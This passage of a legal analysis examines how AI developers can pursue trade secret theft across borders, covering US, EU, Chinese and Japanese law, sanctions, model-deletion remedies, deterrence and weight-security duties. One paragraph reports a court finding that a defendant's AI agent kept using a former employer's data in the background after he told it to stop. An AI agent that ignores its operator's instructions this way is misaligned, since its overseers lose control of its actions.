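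*More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit's Motorola Decision* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2024) expresses surprise at how easily the court applied a criminal provision to civil suits. It argues that the result is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's concern about applying American law abroad, particularly in intellectual property cases. Hytera similarly objected that patent, copyright and trademark law do not reach conduct abroad in the same way. The Seventh Circuit ordered a substantial cut in Motorola's copyright damages, partly because the Copyright Act has no equivalent of section 1837.

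The objection to the wording is serious, since Congress could easily have written "offense or misappropriation" in 2016. But reading the civil claim as purely domestic would also be odd. Prosecutors could then charge a Hytera engineer over conduct in Malaysia, but Motorola could not sue over the same conduct, even though a criminal case requires more proof. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2025. The Seventh Circuit's decision binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, so a court in California could still disagree.

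### What Motorola has collected

The jury awarded Motorola $764.6 million. The trial judge reduced this to $543.7 million, mostly because the jury had counted both Hytera's profits and the research costs Hytera had avoided. The appeals court upheld the $407.4 million awarded under the DTSA, of which $135.8 million was compensation and $271.6 million was punitive damages.

Motorola has found collecting money harder than winning court orders. The judge had also ordered Hytera to pay all its profits on the infringing radios from July 2019 onwards as a royalty. Hytera did not pay on time, and a judge held it in contempt. In September 2023, it put about $56 million into escrow. The Seventh Circuit wrote that Hytera had deleted stolen documents instead of producing them, presented fabricated evidence about its research costs and obstructed Motorola's attempts to find out what Hytera could pay.

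Hytera also launched a new range, the H-Series, and asked a court in Shenzhen to declare that the range did not use Motorola's secrets. Judge Martha Pacold ordered Hytera to stop pursuing the Chinese case. In April 2024, she found that Hytera had not obeyed, banned it from selling two-way radios anywhere in the world and fined it $1 million a day. IP Update's *Back in the USA* (2024) reports that the Seventh Circuit suspended these penalties two weeks later because Hytera had by then done all it could to withdraw from the Chinese case.

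The American court then decided the point itself in August 2025. Its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) called the H-Series "substantially the same product" and ordered Hytera to pay $59.3 million in unpaid royalties on it, plus $11.2 million in interest.

Pacold could put pressure on Hytera because Hytera wanted to keep selling in the United States. A US court generally has power over a foreign company only if the company has deliberately done something connected with the United States and the dispute arises from it. In a federal case, a plaintiff can count the company's contacts with the whole country if no single state's courts could hear the claim. Hytera's US sales and trade shows easily met this test. A developer in Shenzhen that serves only Chinese customers might not meet it, and could ignore a US lawsuit.

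Evidence in China is also hard to obtain. Chinese law forbids foreigners to collect evidence there without official permission, and since 2021 it has forbidden anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court without approval. A US judge can still order a defendant to produce the data. If the defendant refuses, the judge can let the jury infer that the data would have hurt its case, but this threat works only if the defendant has appeared in the case.

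A winner also can't count on Chinese courts to enforce an American award. The two countries have no treaty on enforcing civil judgments, though Chinese courts have enforced some American commercial ones since 2017. Guidance that China's Supreme People's Court issued at the end of 2021 generally made recognition easier, but it left out judgments about intellectual property and unfair competition. The guidance also lets courts refuse damages that go well beyond the actual loss, and two thirds of Motorola's DTSA award was punitive.

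### Stopping goods at the border

A company that cannot reach the taker may still be able to keep the taker's products out of the United States. Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 lets the International Trade Commission (ITC), a federal agency, ban imports that involve unfair competition. *TianRui v. ITC* (2011) established that the unfair act can take place entirely abroad.

Amsted Industries, an American maker of cast steel railway wheels, had licensed a secret process to a Chinese foundry, Datong. After failing to get its own licence, TianRui, another Chinese company, hired nine of Datong's employees and began making wheels that it sold in the United States. The ITC found that TianRui had misappropriated the process and banned imports of the wheels for ten years.

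TianRui argued that American law could not govern what Chinese employees told a Chinese employer in China. The Federal Circuit upheld the ban two to one, reasoning that section 337 is about imports, so Congress must have had foreign conduct in mind. The ITC was not policing Chinese foundries, because TianRui could still use the process for wheels it sold elsewhere. The court found no real conflict with Chinese law, which also prohibits misappropriation. Judge Kimberly Moore dissented, arguing that Congress had not authorised the agency to judge conduct that took place entirely in China.

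Amsted's American plants no longer used the stolen process and made wheels by a different one. The court considered it enough that the imported wheels competed with Amsted's. An AI developer could likewise complain about the theft of a method it no longer used, if the rival's product harmed its American business.

Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* says that most section 337 cases finish within 16 to 18 months, and that the ITC does not need power over the foreign company because the case is about the goods. But the ITC cannot award damages. A larger problem for AI developers is *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), in which the Federal Circuit held that the agency has authority over material things but not over data sent electronically. The ITC could ban a server built from chip designs stolen from Google, and perhaps a robot whose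 software was trained with Alder's formula, but not a chatbot that Americans reach over the internet.

### What other countries' laws offer

The EU Trade Secrets Directive restricts goods that benefit from a stolen secret, including imports. The restrictions apply only if the trader knew, or had reason to know, that the goods came from misuse of a secret, and if the goods' design, characteristics, functioning, production process or marketing benefits "significantly" from that secret.

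Suppose a Chinese company uses Alder's formula to train the navigation system of a warehouse robot, and a German firm imports the robots. Once Alder has warned the importer, it could ask a German court to stop the sales and order a recall. Unlike the ITC, the court could also award damages. The two sides would argue over the word "significantly". If the formula made the training a third cheaper without improving the robot, Alder could say that the production process had benefited. The importer would answer that training the software was a tiny part of the cost of making a robot.

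China's law can be better for a plaintiff than foreigners tend to expect. Since 2019, the Anti-Unfair Competition Law has shifted part of the burden of proof to the accused. If the holder offers preliminary evidence that it protected the information and that someone infringed it, the accused must prove that the information is not a trade secret. If the holder also shows that the accused had an opportunity to get the secret and is using substantially the same information, the accused must prove that it did not infringe.

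That rule would have helped in a case like xAI's against OpenAI, where any evidence of use was on the defendant's servers. But the holder still has to show that the two sets of information are substantially the same, and China has nothing like American discovery. Alder cannot buy its rival's training configuration to compare with its own, as the owner of a stolen machine design could do with a rival's machine.

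Chinese courts have granted strong remedies in some cases. In 2013, a Shanghai court ordered a former employee of the American drug company Eli Lilly not to disclose or use 21 files he had downloaded, much as a California court later restrained Xuechen Li. In 2024, the Supreme People's Court awarded the carmaker Geely about 640 million yuan, roughly $90 million, against WM Motor, which had hired nearly 40 of Geely's staff. Both carmakers were Chinese, so the award is weak evidence of how a foreign AI developer would do against a company that Beijing considers strategic.

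The latest revision, in force since October 2025, kept the rules on burden of proof and added a clause that applies the law to conduct abroad that disrupts competition in China and harms businesses or consumers there. A Chinese developer could try to use the clause if one of its engineers took a training method to California. Japan has gone further in civil cases. Since April 2024, its courts have been able to hear suits and apply Japanese law when a secret that a business keeps in Japan is misused abroad, unless the business uses the secret only outside Japan.

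Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also punish trade secret offences more heavily if the offender means the secret for use abroad.

| Country | Maximum for an ordinary offence | Maximum if the secret is for use abroad |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 10 years, or a fine of 500 million won | 15 years, or a fine of 1.5 billion won |
| Taiwan | 5 years and NT$10 million | 10 years and NT$50 million |
| Japan | 10 years and ¥20 million | 10 years and ¥30 million |

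Courts in these countries can raise some of the fines if the offender made a large profit. South Korea and Taiwan have even harsher laws for technologies that their governments have listed as strategic. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over secrets from the chipmaker TSMC's most advanced production process. They alleged that the purpose was to help Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with equipment.

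For the offences in the table, prosecutors do not have to connect the offender to a foreign government. Under such a law, Ding's prosecutors would not have needed to prove that he meant to benefit the Chinese state, and his plan to use Google's designs at a startup in Shanghai would probably have been enough. The drawback is that the heavier penalty depends on where the secret is going, even if nobody there threatens the country it came from. An engineer who took a formula from Seoul to a startup in Toronto could face five more years in prison than one who took it to a startup in Seoul.

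### Claims against a state

The TRIPS treaty may be of limited help to a developer when another country's courts do not help. Besides setting a minimum standard of protection, it requires members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to give holders of secrets fair civil procedures, including injunctions and damages. It does not require them to make trade secret theft a crime, set up separate courts for intellectual property, or give such cases extra resources.

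Only a government can bring a claim under the treaty, so Alder would first have to persuade the US government to bring one. The US would then have to show that China had broken its obligations, for instance because its courts systematically refused to hear trade secret claims. A theft by a Chinese company would not prove that, and neither would one bad court ruling. If Chinese intelligence officers had stolen the formula from servers in Oregon, China could argue that Article 39 concerns the protection it offers under its own law, not what its agents do elsewhere. It could also invoke the treaty's national security exception.

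Even a successful claim would bring Alder no money. The WTO asks the losing country to change its practice and, if it refuses, may allow the winner to raise trade barriers. The loser can block the result by appealing, because the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, when American objections to new appointments left it with too few members. In 2018, just after publishing a long report accusing China of stealing trade secrets by hacking, the United States brought a WTO case against China. The case challenged only China's written rules on technology licences, which were much easier to prove, and it later lapsed.

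Suing the foreign government in an American court is no easier. Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, a foreign state is immune from civil suits unless an exception applies. The most relevant exception covers commercial activity, meaning the kind of thing a private business does. If the activity took place abroad, it must have had a direct effect in the United States. Another exception covers some wrongs that cause injury in the United States, but several courts require the whole wrong to have happened there, which excludes most hacking from abroad.

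In *Broidy Capital Management v. Qatar* (2020), the American businessman Elliott Broidy sued Qatar for trade secret theft, among other claims, alleging that it had hackers steal his emails, which reached journalists. The Ninth Circuit held that Qatar was immune because secretly breaking into a critic's email is not commercial activity. Because Broidy did not accuse Qatar of using his secrets in a business, a developer could still argue that a state that steals model weights and runs them as a paid service is engaged in commercial activity. That argument is plausible for the paid service but weaker for the theft, and the state would describe the whole operation as intelligence work.

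Companies majority-owned directly by a foreign government get the same immunity, but their ordinary business usually falls within the commercial exception. Their subsidiaries do not qualify, because the state owns them only indirectly. In 2023, the Supreme Court held that the Act does not protect state-owned companies from criminal prosecution. A plaintiff that defeats immunity and wins must still find property to collect from, and the Act separately protects most state property that is not in commercial use.

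### Sanctions

Foley & Lardner describe American sanctions as a way of filling the gap left by lawsuits that cannot reach whoever benefits from a theft. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act became law in January 2023, but the government did not use it for more than three years. U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* sets out what the President must determine before listing someone under its main provision:

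1. The target is a foreign person, which means it is not an American citizen, a permanent resident, a company formed in the United States or anyone who is in the country.
2. It knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets belonging to US persons.
3. The theft took place on or after 5 January 2023.
4. The theft is reasonably likely to cause, or has materially contributed to, a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability.

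"Knowingly" here includes cases where the target should have known. The Act also covers anyone who gave significant support to such a theft, companies that a listed party owns or controls, and the chief executives and directors of listed companies. The President must impose at least five of twelve possible sanctions on each listed company, but may waive them in the national interest. The Act expires in January 2030.

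The State Department first used the Act on 24 February 2026, in response to Peter Williams's theft of hacking tools. It listed Operation Zero, the Russian broker that had bought the tools for $1.3 million, its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and a company he had set up in the United Arab Emirates. The department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) says the Emirati company was probably meant in part to get around existing sanctions on Russian bank accounts. King & Spalding note that the Act's Senate sponsors were thinking mainly of China.

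Next, on 19 October 2026, the government sanctioned five Chinese firms, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). They were Ding's company Shanghai Zhisuan, the startup investor MiraclePlus, two MiraclePlus funds, and an investment vehicle that one of the funds owns. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury office that administers sanctions, gives the details for the funds. The measures freeze the funds' property in the United States and stop Americans from dealing with them, except to import goods. They also limit large loans from American banks, block foreign exchange and bank transfers under US jurisdiction, and ban significant American investment in the funds. The government had chosen the same five sanctions for Operation Zero.

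EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports that customers and partners of MiraclePlus have until 19 January 2027 to end their dealings with it, but that those of Zhisuan got no such period. Ding is not on the list and probably could not be, because his green card makes him a US person.

China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

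The main objection to these listings is that they need no trial. The government makes the accusation, decides whether it is true and imposes the penalty, and its report to Congress may include a classified part that the target never sees. The standard of proof is also far lower than in a criminal court. Two months before Ding was listed, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of economic espionage, a ruling the Justice Department is appealing. The judge described the theft as "feeble", which raises doubt about whether it was a significant threat to the United States. Ding had also taken more than half of the documents in the case before the period the Act covers.

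The government would reply that sanctions control who may do business with Americans, which foreign companies have no right to do, and that they are meant to prevent future harm rather than punish a crime. Waiting for a trial could mean waiting forever, because a company in Shanghai can stay away. A listed company can ask the Treasury to remove it from the list and can challenge the decision in an American court. Judges usually defer to the government on national security, but in 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi persuaded a federal judge to suspend its listing as a Chinese military company, and the Pentagon then removed the company from its list.

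This reply is fairly strong for Zhisuan, because a jury had already convicted its founder of theft and the Act does not require intent to benefit a foreign government. It is much weaker for MiraclePlus, which no court has found guilty or liable for any wrongdoing. As EconoTimes points out, the government's finding does not establish that MiraclePlus took Google's material. The government's stated ground was MiraclePlus's investment in Zhisuan, and the provision on supporters does not contain the word "knowingly". A civil court would have asked whether MiraclePlus had reason to know that the technology was stolen.

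Foley & Lardner expect the government to use the Act most aggressively in fields such as AI, and note that the "significant threat" standard gives it wide discretion. The victim of the theft has no control over whether the government imposes sanctions and gets no money from them. Their effect depends partly on how much the target needs dollars or American suppliers. Two of the listed MiraclePlus funds hold Chinese currency, so the sanctions may hurt them less than they would hurt a startup that relies on American cloud services. Because the Act exempts imports of goods, a sanctioned company may still ship its robots to the United States unless the ITC bans them.

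### From London to Shenzhen

Suppose Alder is a Californian laboratory with a London office. A British engineer in that office downloads Alder's training schedule from a server in Oregon, resigns and moves to Shenzhen. A private company there called Larch uses the schedule to train a model, although it has good reason to know that the schedule was stolen. Larch sells the model only in China.

| | United States | England | China |
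|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law apply? | Probably, because the file came from Oregon | Yes, to the copying in London | Yes, to the use in Shenzhen |
| Does the court have power over the taker? | Probably over the engineer; doubtful over Larch | Over the engineer; doubtful over Larch | Over both |
| What evidence is within reach? | Alder's server logs | Devices and papers the engineer left behind | Larch's training files, without American-style discovery |
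| What can a judgment reach? | Little or nothing | The engineer's savings and property in Britain | Larch's bank accounts and business |

The best precedent for suing the engineer in an American court is *MacDermid v. Deiter* (2012). An employee in Canada had emailed herself confidential files from her employer's server in Connecticut, and an appeals court held that she could be sued in Connecticut because she knew the server was there. If Alder's schedule had been on a London server, and nobody had done anything with it in the United States, section 1837 would not apply and Alder would have no DTSA claim.

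England is the best place for Alder to start, if it acts before the engineer leaves. An English judge can authorise a search of the engineer's home without warning and freeze assets worldwide. A criminal case would be harder, because English law does not treat copying confidential information as theft, and the offence of obtaining trade secrets under the National Security Act 2023 applies only if there is a link to a foreign power. If the engineer later returned to London and American prosecutors asked for extradition, they would have to show that the conduct was also a crime in Britain, perhaps as computer misuse or fraud.

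But only a Chinese court can readily make Larch stop. Alder could take copies of the engineer's files from London to Shenzhen and ask the court to shift the burden of proof to Larch. It would also have to describe the schedule in detail in the country where it least wants the schedule to spread. The court can hear the case in private, but Larch's side would still see the description. If Alder expects its rivals to find the schedule within ten months anyway, it may reasonably decide the risk is not worth taking.

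Alder's position would be much stronger if Larch began selling to Americans. A US court would then probably have power over Larch, the *Motorola* rule would let Alder claim Larch's profits from every country, and Larch would have American business to lose. If Larch stayed in China and the US government considered the theft a significant enough threat, the government could list both Larch and the engineer, since neither is a US person, but Larch could keep using the schedule to train models in Shenzhen.

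## Remedies, deterrence and rules that act before a theft

If Cedar uses Alder's secret, a court with power over Cedar can order it to stop, make it pay, or both. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil proceedings*, the part of the DTSA that covers lawsuits, Alder has three years to sue from the day it discovered, or should have discovered, the misappropriation. An AI secret can lose most of its value long before that deadline.

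Suppose Alder spends $100 million on experiments that lead to a new training method, and starts using it on 1 January. Its rivals are on course to find the method themselves by the end of September, so Alder has a nine-month lead. On the last day of February, an engineer takes the method to Cedar, one of those rivals, which starts training with it the next day. Cedar now has the method seven months earlier than if it had found it independently.

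### Ordering the taker to stop

A temporary restraining order lasts for days or weeks, and a preliminary injunction normally lasts until the trial ends. To get a preliminary injunction, Alder has to show that it is likely to win and would suffer harm without one that money could not repair. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest.

Capconvert, a search marketing agency, won a preliminary injunction in May 2026 against Benjamin Brown, a former employee whose new company, Signyl, had no clients yet. The judge found that Signyl could still do harm later. He also asked how much an injunction would shut down, according to *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets* (2026), a post on a law blog. A judge would be much more reluctant to shut down a model with millions of users.

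Some small AI companies get a court order quickly because the other side agrees to it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Jury Simulator Cofounder Blocked From Using Trade Secrets* (2025) reports that Juries.ai, which makes an AI jury simulator, sued its fired cofounder in late 2025 and obtained a permanent injunction in less than a month.

If Alder gets its injunction on 1 June, Cedar will have used the method for three months. An order that ended in September, when rivals would have found the method anyway, would let Cedar keep the advantage it gained. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, reprinted in Full Court Press' *Section 2 Injunctive Relief*, therefore lets a court extend an injunction beyond the life of the secret to remove the taker's commercial advantage, so Alder could ask for an order lasting until the end of December. The DTSA has no equivalent sentence, but it allows injunctions on any reasonable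 terms.

In *Winston Research*, a 1965 case about tape recorders, an appeals court upheld a two-year injunction although the secrets were already public. A Rutgers summary explains that the former employees had started making competing products sooner than honest competitors could. Courts do not always limit an injunction to this head start. Akin Gump's *District court permanent injunction includes the reassignment of patent applications* describes defendants who asked for a three-and-a-half-year limit. The judge refused because no other company had developed a competing product and nothing showed that anyone could. Cedar would have a better argument for a limit, since AI developers often catch up with one another.

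Someone must still work out how long catching up would have taken. Oswald (2024) doubts that busy trial judges can routinely make such precise calculations when trade secrets are so hard to measure. In Alder's case, the experts might honestly disagree about whether its lead was four months or fourteen.

The DTSA also allows a judge to order an emergency seizure without warning the other side, but only in "extraordinary circumstances". Alder would have to show that the holder would evade an ordinary court order, and would hide or destroy the material if warned. Federal officers carry out the seizure, and the court keeps the material, so Alder does not get to look through Cedar's files. A hearing follows within seven days. Alder must post security in advance and may have to pay damages if the seizure was wrongful or excessive.

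This procedure could help if an engineer were about to board a flight with a drive full of model weights. It doesn't help if the engineer has memorized a method, and American officers cannot seize a server in Shenzhen. A judge cannot order a seizure if a lesser order would be enough, and ordinary orders can have much the same effect, as when the court made Xuechen Li surrender his devices to xAI's examiners.

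### What the taker has to pay

If the judge instead refuses a preliminary injunction and the case reaches trial two years later, Cedar will have had the full seven months, and an injunction would achieve little. The DTSA offers several ways to calculate compensation.

| Measure | Possible award to Alder |
|---|---|
| Actual loss | $30 million in profits that Alder lost to Cedar from March to September |
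| Unjust enrichment, measured by Cedar's profits | A further $8 million that Cedar earned from customers Alder would not have won |
| Unjust enrichment, measured by the costs Cedar avoided | Up to $100 million, the cost of Alder's experiments |
| Reasonable royalty, in place of the other measures | $21 million, if a licence would have cost $3 million a month |

Alder can recover both its own losses and Cedar's gains, as long as it does not count the same money twice. Alder's lost profits and Cedar's other profits would together come to $38 million. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the judge can add exemplary damages of up to twice the compensation, for a total of up to $114 million. If compensation were instead based on avoided costs of $100 million, the total could reach $300 million.

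The judge can also make Cedar pay Alder's legal fees. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns that employers can forfeit exemplary damages and fees if their confidentiality agreements omit a notice about whistleblowers' rights. They lose these only in suits against employees who did not get the notice, so Alder could still claim exemplary damages from Cedar.

Cedar would dispute the $100 million, because Alder's figure includes failed attempts, some of which a later researcher might have skipped. If Cedar could show that it would have found the method by September for $40 million, its avoided costs would be only $40 million.

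American appeals courts also disagree about when a plaintiff can recover avoided costs at all. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), a jury awarded TriZetto about $285 million for research costs that Syntel had avoided, although Syntel had used the secrets for only one job and made a profit of $823,899 on it. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, threw out the award. It reasoned that an injunction had already stopped any further use and that the secrets were still as valuable to TriZetto as before. A new trial on damages ended with $70 million for lost profits, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Recovering Avoided Costs as Damages (Part 2)?*

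The federal appeals court that covers Texas took a different view two years later. Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) had licensed insurance software to Transamerica, and Tata Consultancy Services maintained that software while building a rival product, BaNCS. CSC found out when someone at Tata mistakenly copied a CSC employee on an email containing excerpts of CSC's source code. The trial judge awarded CSC $56 million for the costs Tata had avoided and $112 million in exemplary damages, and banned Tata from using the version of BaNCS built with the secrets (Judge Higginson, *Computer Sciences v. Tata Consultancy*, 2025).

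The Fifth Circuit (2025) let CSC keep the money, holding that the DTSA does not require a plaintiff to prove its own loss to recover the taker's gains. But it removed the ban on BaNCS. If Tata had spent $56 million on honest development, it would have had a product it could use, so making Tata pay that cost and also give up the product would count the same benefit twice. Tata still may not use CSC's secrets themselves.

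The Supreme Court declined to hear Tata's appeal in June 2026, so the circuits still disagree (Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Allows Circuit Split to Persist* (2026)). Alder would have a better chance of recovering avoided costs in Texas than in New York.

### Whether a court can order a model's deletion

An American court can probably order Cedar to delete a model, although the DTSA does not mention models. The statute lets judges prevent further misappropriation and require "affirmative actions" to protect a secret. In a 2025 case against a company called Groomore, a U.S. District Court partly granted a request for an order to identify, quarantine and destroy stolen information. If Cedar had copied Alder's weights, or adjusted a copy of them to make its own model, ordering deletion would be an ordinary use of this power, because Cedar would have the secret for as long as it kept the file.

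A model that Cedar itself trained with Alder's method is a harder case, because its weights may reveal nothing about the method. Deleting the model would then take away Cedar's gain without making the secret safer. Alder would have to argue either that selling access to the model is a continuing use of the method, a question courts have not settled, or that deletion is a reasonable way to remove Cedar's head start.

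The best-known deletion orders come from consumer protection and privacy law. Since 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used its powers in those fields to make companies destroy models trained on personal data they had obtained unlawfully. The first order was against Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested data from Facebook users, and later targets included the photo app Everalbum and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Alder cannot use the FTC's powers. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) found that no court had yet ruled on when such an order is appropriate.

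Wilf-Townsend accepts that ordering a company to delete a model has advantages. A company that has finished training no longer needs the data, so an order to delete only the data lets it keep most of what it gained. Deleting the model also means a court doesn't have to calculate that gain in dollars. But the FTC's orders cover any model trained "in whole or in part" on the unlawful data, however little that data contributed. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule and wants courts to consider the company's culpability, the hardship to everyone affected and whether a narrower order would be enough.

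These factors could support deleting Cedar's model or weigh against it. Suppose the model cost $400 million to train and would have cost $440 million without Alder's method. Deletion would destroy something worth at least $400 million to remove a saving of $40 million, and it would hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. A royalty or a seven-month pause in sales would be closer to what Cedar gained. Deletion would be easier to justify if Cedar's managers had asked for the method knowing that it was stolen, or if the model would not work without it.

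Researchers are developing "machine unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of particular training data without destroying the whole model. The lawyer Su Li discusses it as a possible remedy in copyright cases in *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, but thinks the legal obstacles are larger than the technical ones. In March 2025, a judge refused to grant music publishers a preliminary injunction against Anthropic's Claude, partly because the order they wanted was too vague. Unlearning would be even less suitable for Alder, because a training method affects every weight in the model and there is no set of examples to remove.

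Under the *Tata* decision, Alder may also have to choose between money and deletion of Cedar's model. If Alder collects the full cost of developing the method, Cedar can argue that it has now paid for what it built. Alder would do better to ask for deletion if it is still losing customers to the model, and for avoided costs if newer models have already replaced it.

A court can also bar the use of an AI system without ordering its deletion. The first order in Capconvert's case barred Brown from using any bots or AI agents that anyone had "developed, trained, or prompted" with Capconvert's information. Brown said he had told his agent to stop working, but it went on using the data in the background. In July 2026, a magistrate judge held that he had violated the order because he was responsible for avoiding the use of such agents, not just for telling them to stop (Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’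 AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026)). An order against Cedar would need similar wording to cover any smaller model that Cedar had distilled from the first.

### When the threat of a penalty deters theft

Courts usually act after a secret has gone, so the law protects Alder best if the prospect of a penalty stops people from taking the secret at all. The argument that it does so has four premises:

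1. A person or company tempted to steal compares the likely gain with the likely penalty.
2. The expected penalty is the chance of detection × the chance of proof × the chance of reaching the taker × the size of the penalty.
3. Theft does not pay when the expected penalty exceeds the gain.
4. Trade secret law makes the expected penalty large enough.

The fourth premise may hold for some takers but not others. The table uses invented numbers for three takers. Each percentage assumes the previous step succeeded, so the chance of proof is the chance of proving a theft that Alder has already detected.

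| Taker | Gain | Detection | Proof | Reach | Penalty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | $2 million | 50% | 70% | 95% | $10 million | $3.3 million |
| Rival company | $100 million | 20% | 40% | 90% | $300 million | $21.6 million |
| Intelligence officer abroad | $100,000 | 10% | 30% | 2% | $10 million | $6,000 |

The employee's gain is a better-paid job. The penalty combines a ruined career, legal bills and the risk of prison, and on these numbers it is enough to deter the theft. But if Alder kept poor logs and the chance of detection fell to 25%, the expected penalty would drop below $1.7 million, less than the employee would gain. Ding's sentence of just under a year also suggests that $10 million may be too high for an employee whose theft helped nobody.

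The limit on damages seriously weakens deterrence of the rival company, Cedar. The most Alder can win under the DTSA is three times its compensation. If the compensation equals Cedar's gain, the threat of damages deters Cedar only when Alder has more than a one-in-three chance of detecting the theft, proving it and collecting. In the table, that chance is 7.2%. Even if Alder doubled its chances of both detection and proof, the expected penalty would be $86.4 million, still less than Cedar's gain.

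Cedar would also pay legal fees and lose customers who no longer trusted it. More importantly, managers make a company's decisions. A manager who hopes for a $1 million bonus from a better model but could go to prison for buying a stolen method is in much the same position as the employee. This may be why companies seem to benefit more often from secrets that new hires bring than from thefts they planned themselves.

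The intelligence officer gains a promotion, and even if the penalty were ten times larger, the officer's expected cost would be only $60,000. One such officer, Xu Yanjun, went to prison, but only because he travelled to Belgium. The state that employs the officer might gain $100 million or more, and American courts cannot make it pay.

Yoo (2026), in *Syntel v. TriZetto*, argues that the Second Circuit's approach weakens deterrence further. Under that approach, a company caught while still preparing to use stolen secrets may have to stop but may not have to pay for the research it skipped. Yoo agrees that compensation should not exceed what the owner is due. To preserve deterrence, he suggests that courts award legal fees, exemplary damages or royalties more often. He acknowledges that legal fees do not rise in proportion to the secret's value, and that heavier use of exemplary damages could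 discourage legitimate competition.

Suppose an honest company that hires an engineer from Alder has a 3% chance of wrongly losing a $300 million case. The expected cost of that risk is $9 million on top of salary, and many companies would not hire the engineer at that price. Higher penalties deter more theft, but they also deter honest hiring unless courts can reliably tell the two apart.

The first premise is questionable too. Many employees who take files do not think of it as stealing, because they did the work themselves. The criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on ordinary crime suggests that people respond much more to the chance of being caught than to the severity of the punishment. If that holds for engineers, Alder would gain more from a reliable log of who copied what than from doubled damages.

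### Evidence on whether the law reduces theft

Nobody can count the thefts that victims never notice, so there is little direct evidence that trade secret laws prevent theft. The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of theft, because a rise could mean that theft is more common, that companies detect more of it, or only that suing has become easier.

Surveys record some disputes that never reach a court. In a 2013 survey for the European Commission, about a fifth of 537 companies reported an actual or attempted theft of their trade secrets within the EU over the previous ten years. Only about 40% of those companies went to court. The survey came before the EU Trade Secrets Directive, and nobody has repeated it in a way that would show whether the directive changed anything.

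Economists have mostly studied what companies do when the law gets stronger. Ivan Png found in 2017 that large companies and those in high-tech industries spent more on research after their states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. They may have done so because the law reduced theft, because they merely believed they were safer, or because they could now win compensation after a theft. For AI, the evidence moderately supports the idea that trade secret law encourages investment, but there is very little evidence that it prevents theft.

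### A duty to secure the model

A government can require Alder to protect its models before anyone tries to steal them. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, and for their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

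The word "adequate" is open to wide interpretation. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a more detailed way to comply. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the code's cybersecurity measures as extensive. Developers that sign the code must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing.

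An earlier draft of the Code used a benchmark from RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, sets out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep from stealing its weights.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
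| 2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operation | A hundred experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The RAND researchers thought a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach the fifth level. Alder's method cost $100 million to find, so a state could profitably spend $10 million to steal it. The fourth level would be the lowest that made sense against such an attacker.

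Laboratories tend to describe their security by the attackers they expect to stop, and few rate themselves on RAND's scale. When Anthropic introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said the measures should stop most criminal groups and corporate spies. It excluded sophisticated insiders and states that targeted the company specifically from that claim. This is roughly RAND's third level without its hardest part. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's levels as targets, recommending the second level for models that could help someone make biological weapons, the third for models that greatly speed up AI research, and the fourth for models that could automate it.

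xAI stated in August 2025 that its security was good enough to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. By xAI's own account, Xuechen Li had uploaded its entire source code to a personal account only the month before. A company's description of its own security is weak evidence unless an outsider has tested it.

Strong security is expensive, and much of the cost is researchers' time. If 500 researchers whose work is worth $1 million a year each lose 5% of their time to access requests and locked-down computers, Alder loses $25 million of work a year before it buys any equipment. Small developers would find this harder to afford than large ones. The EU's approach also depends on developers' judgments about themselves. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that so much discretion could weaken the rules, and that governments lack the technical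 staff to check those judgments.

RAND designed its security levels to protect model weights, and securing machines does not stop an engineer from sharing a training method they remember. A security duty therefore complements trade secret law more than it replaces it. The duty is best at protecting files from outsiders, including foreign states that no court can reach, while a lawsuit works best against a known person who has changed jobs.

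### Export controls

Export controls, unlike security duties, can apply to what people say. American export rules cover "technology", meaning the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen without a green card, this counts as an export to China, even if both are in the United States. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

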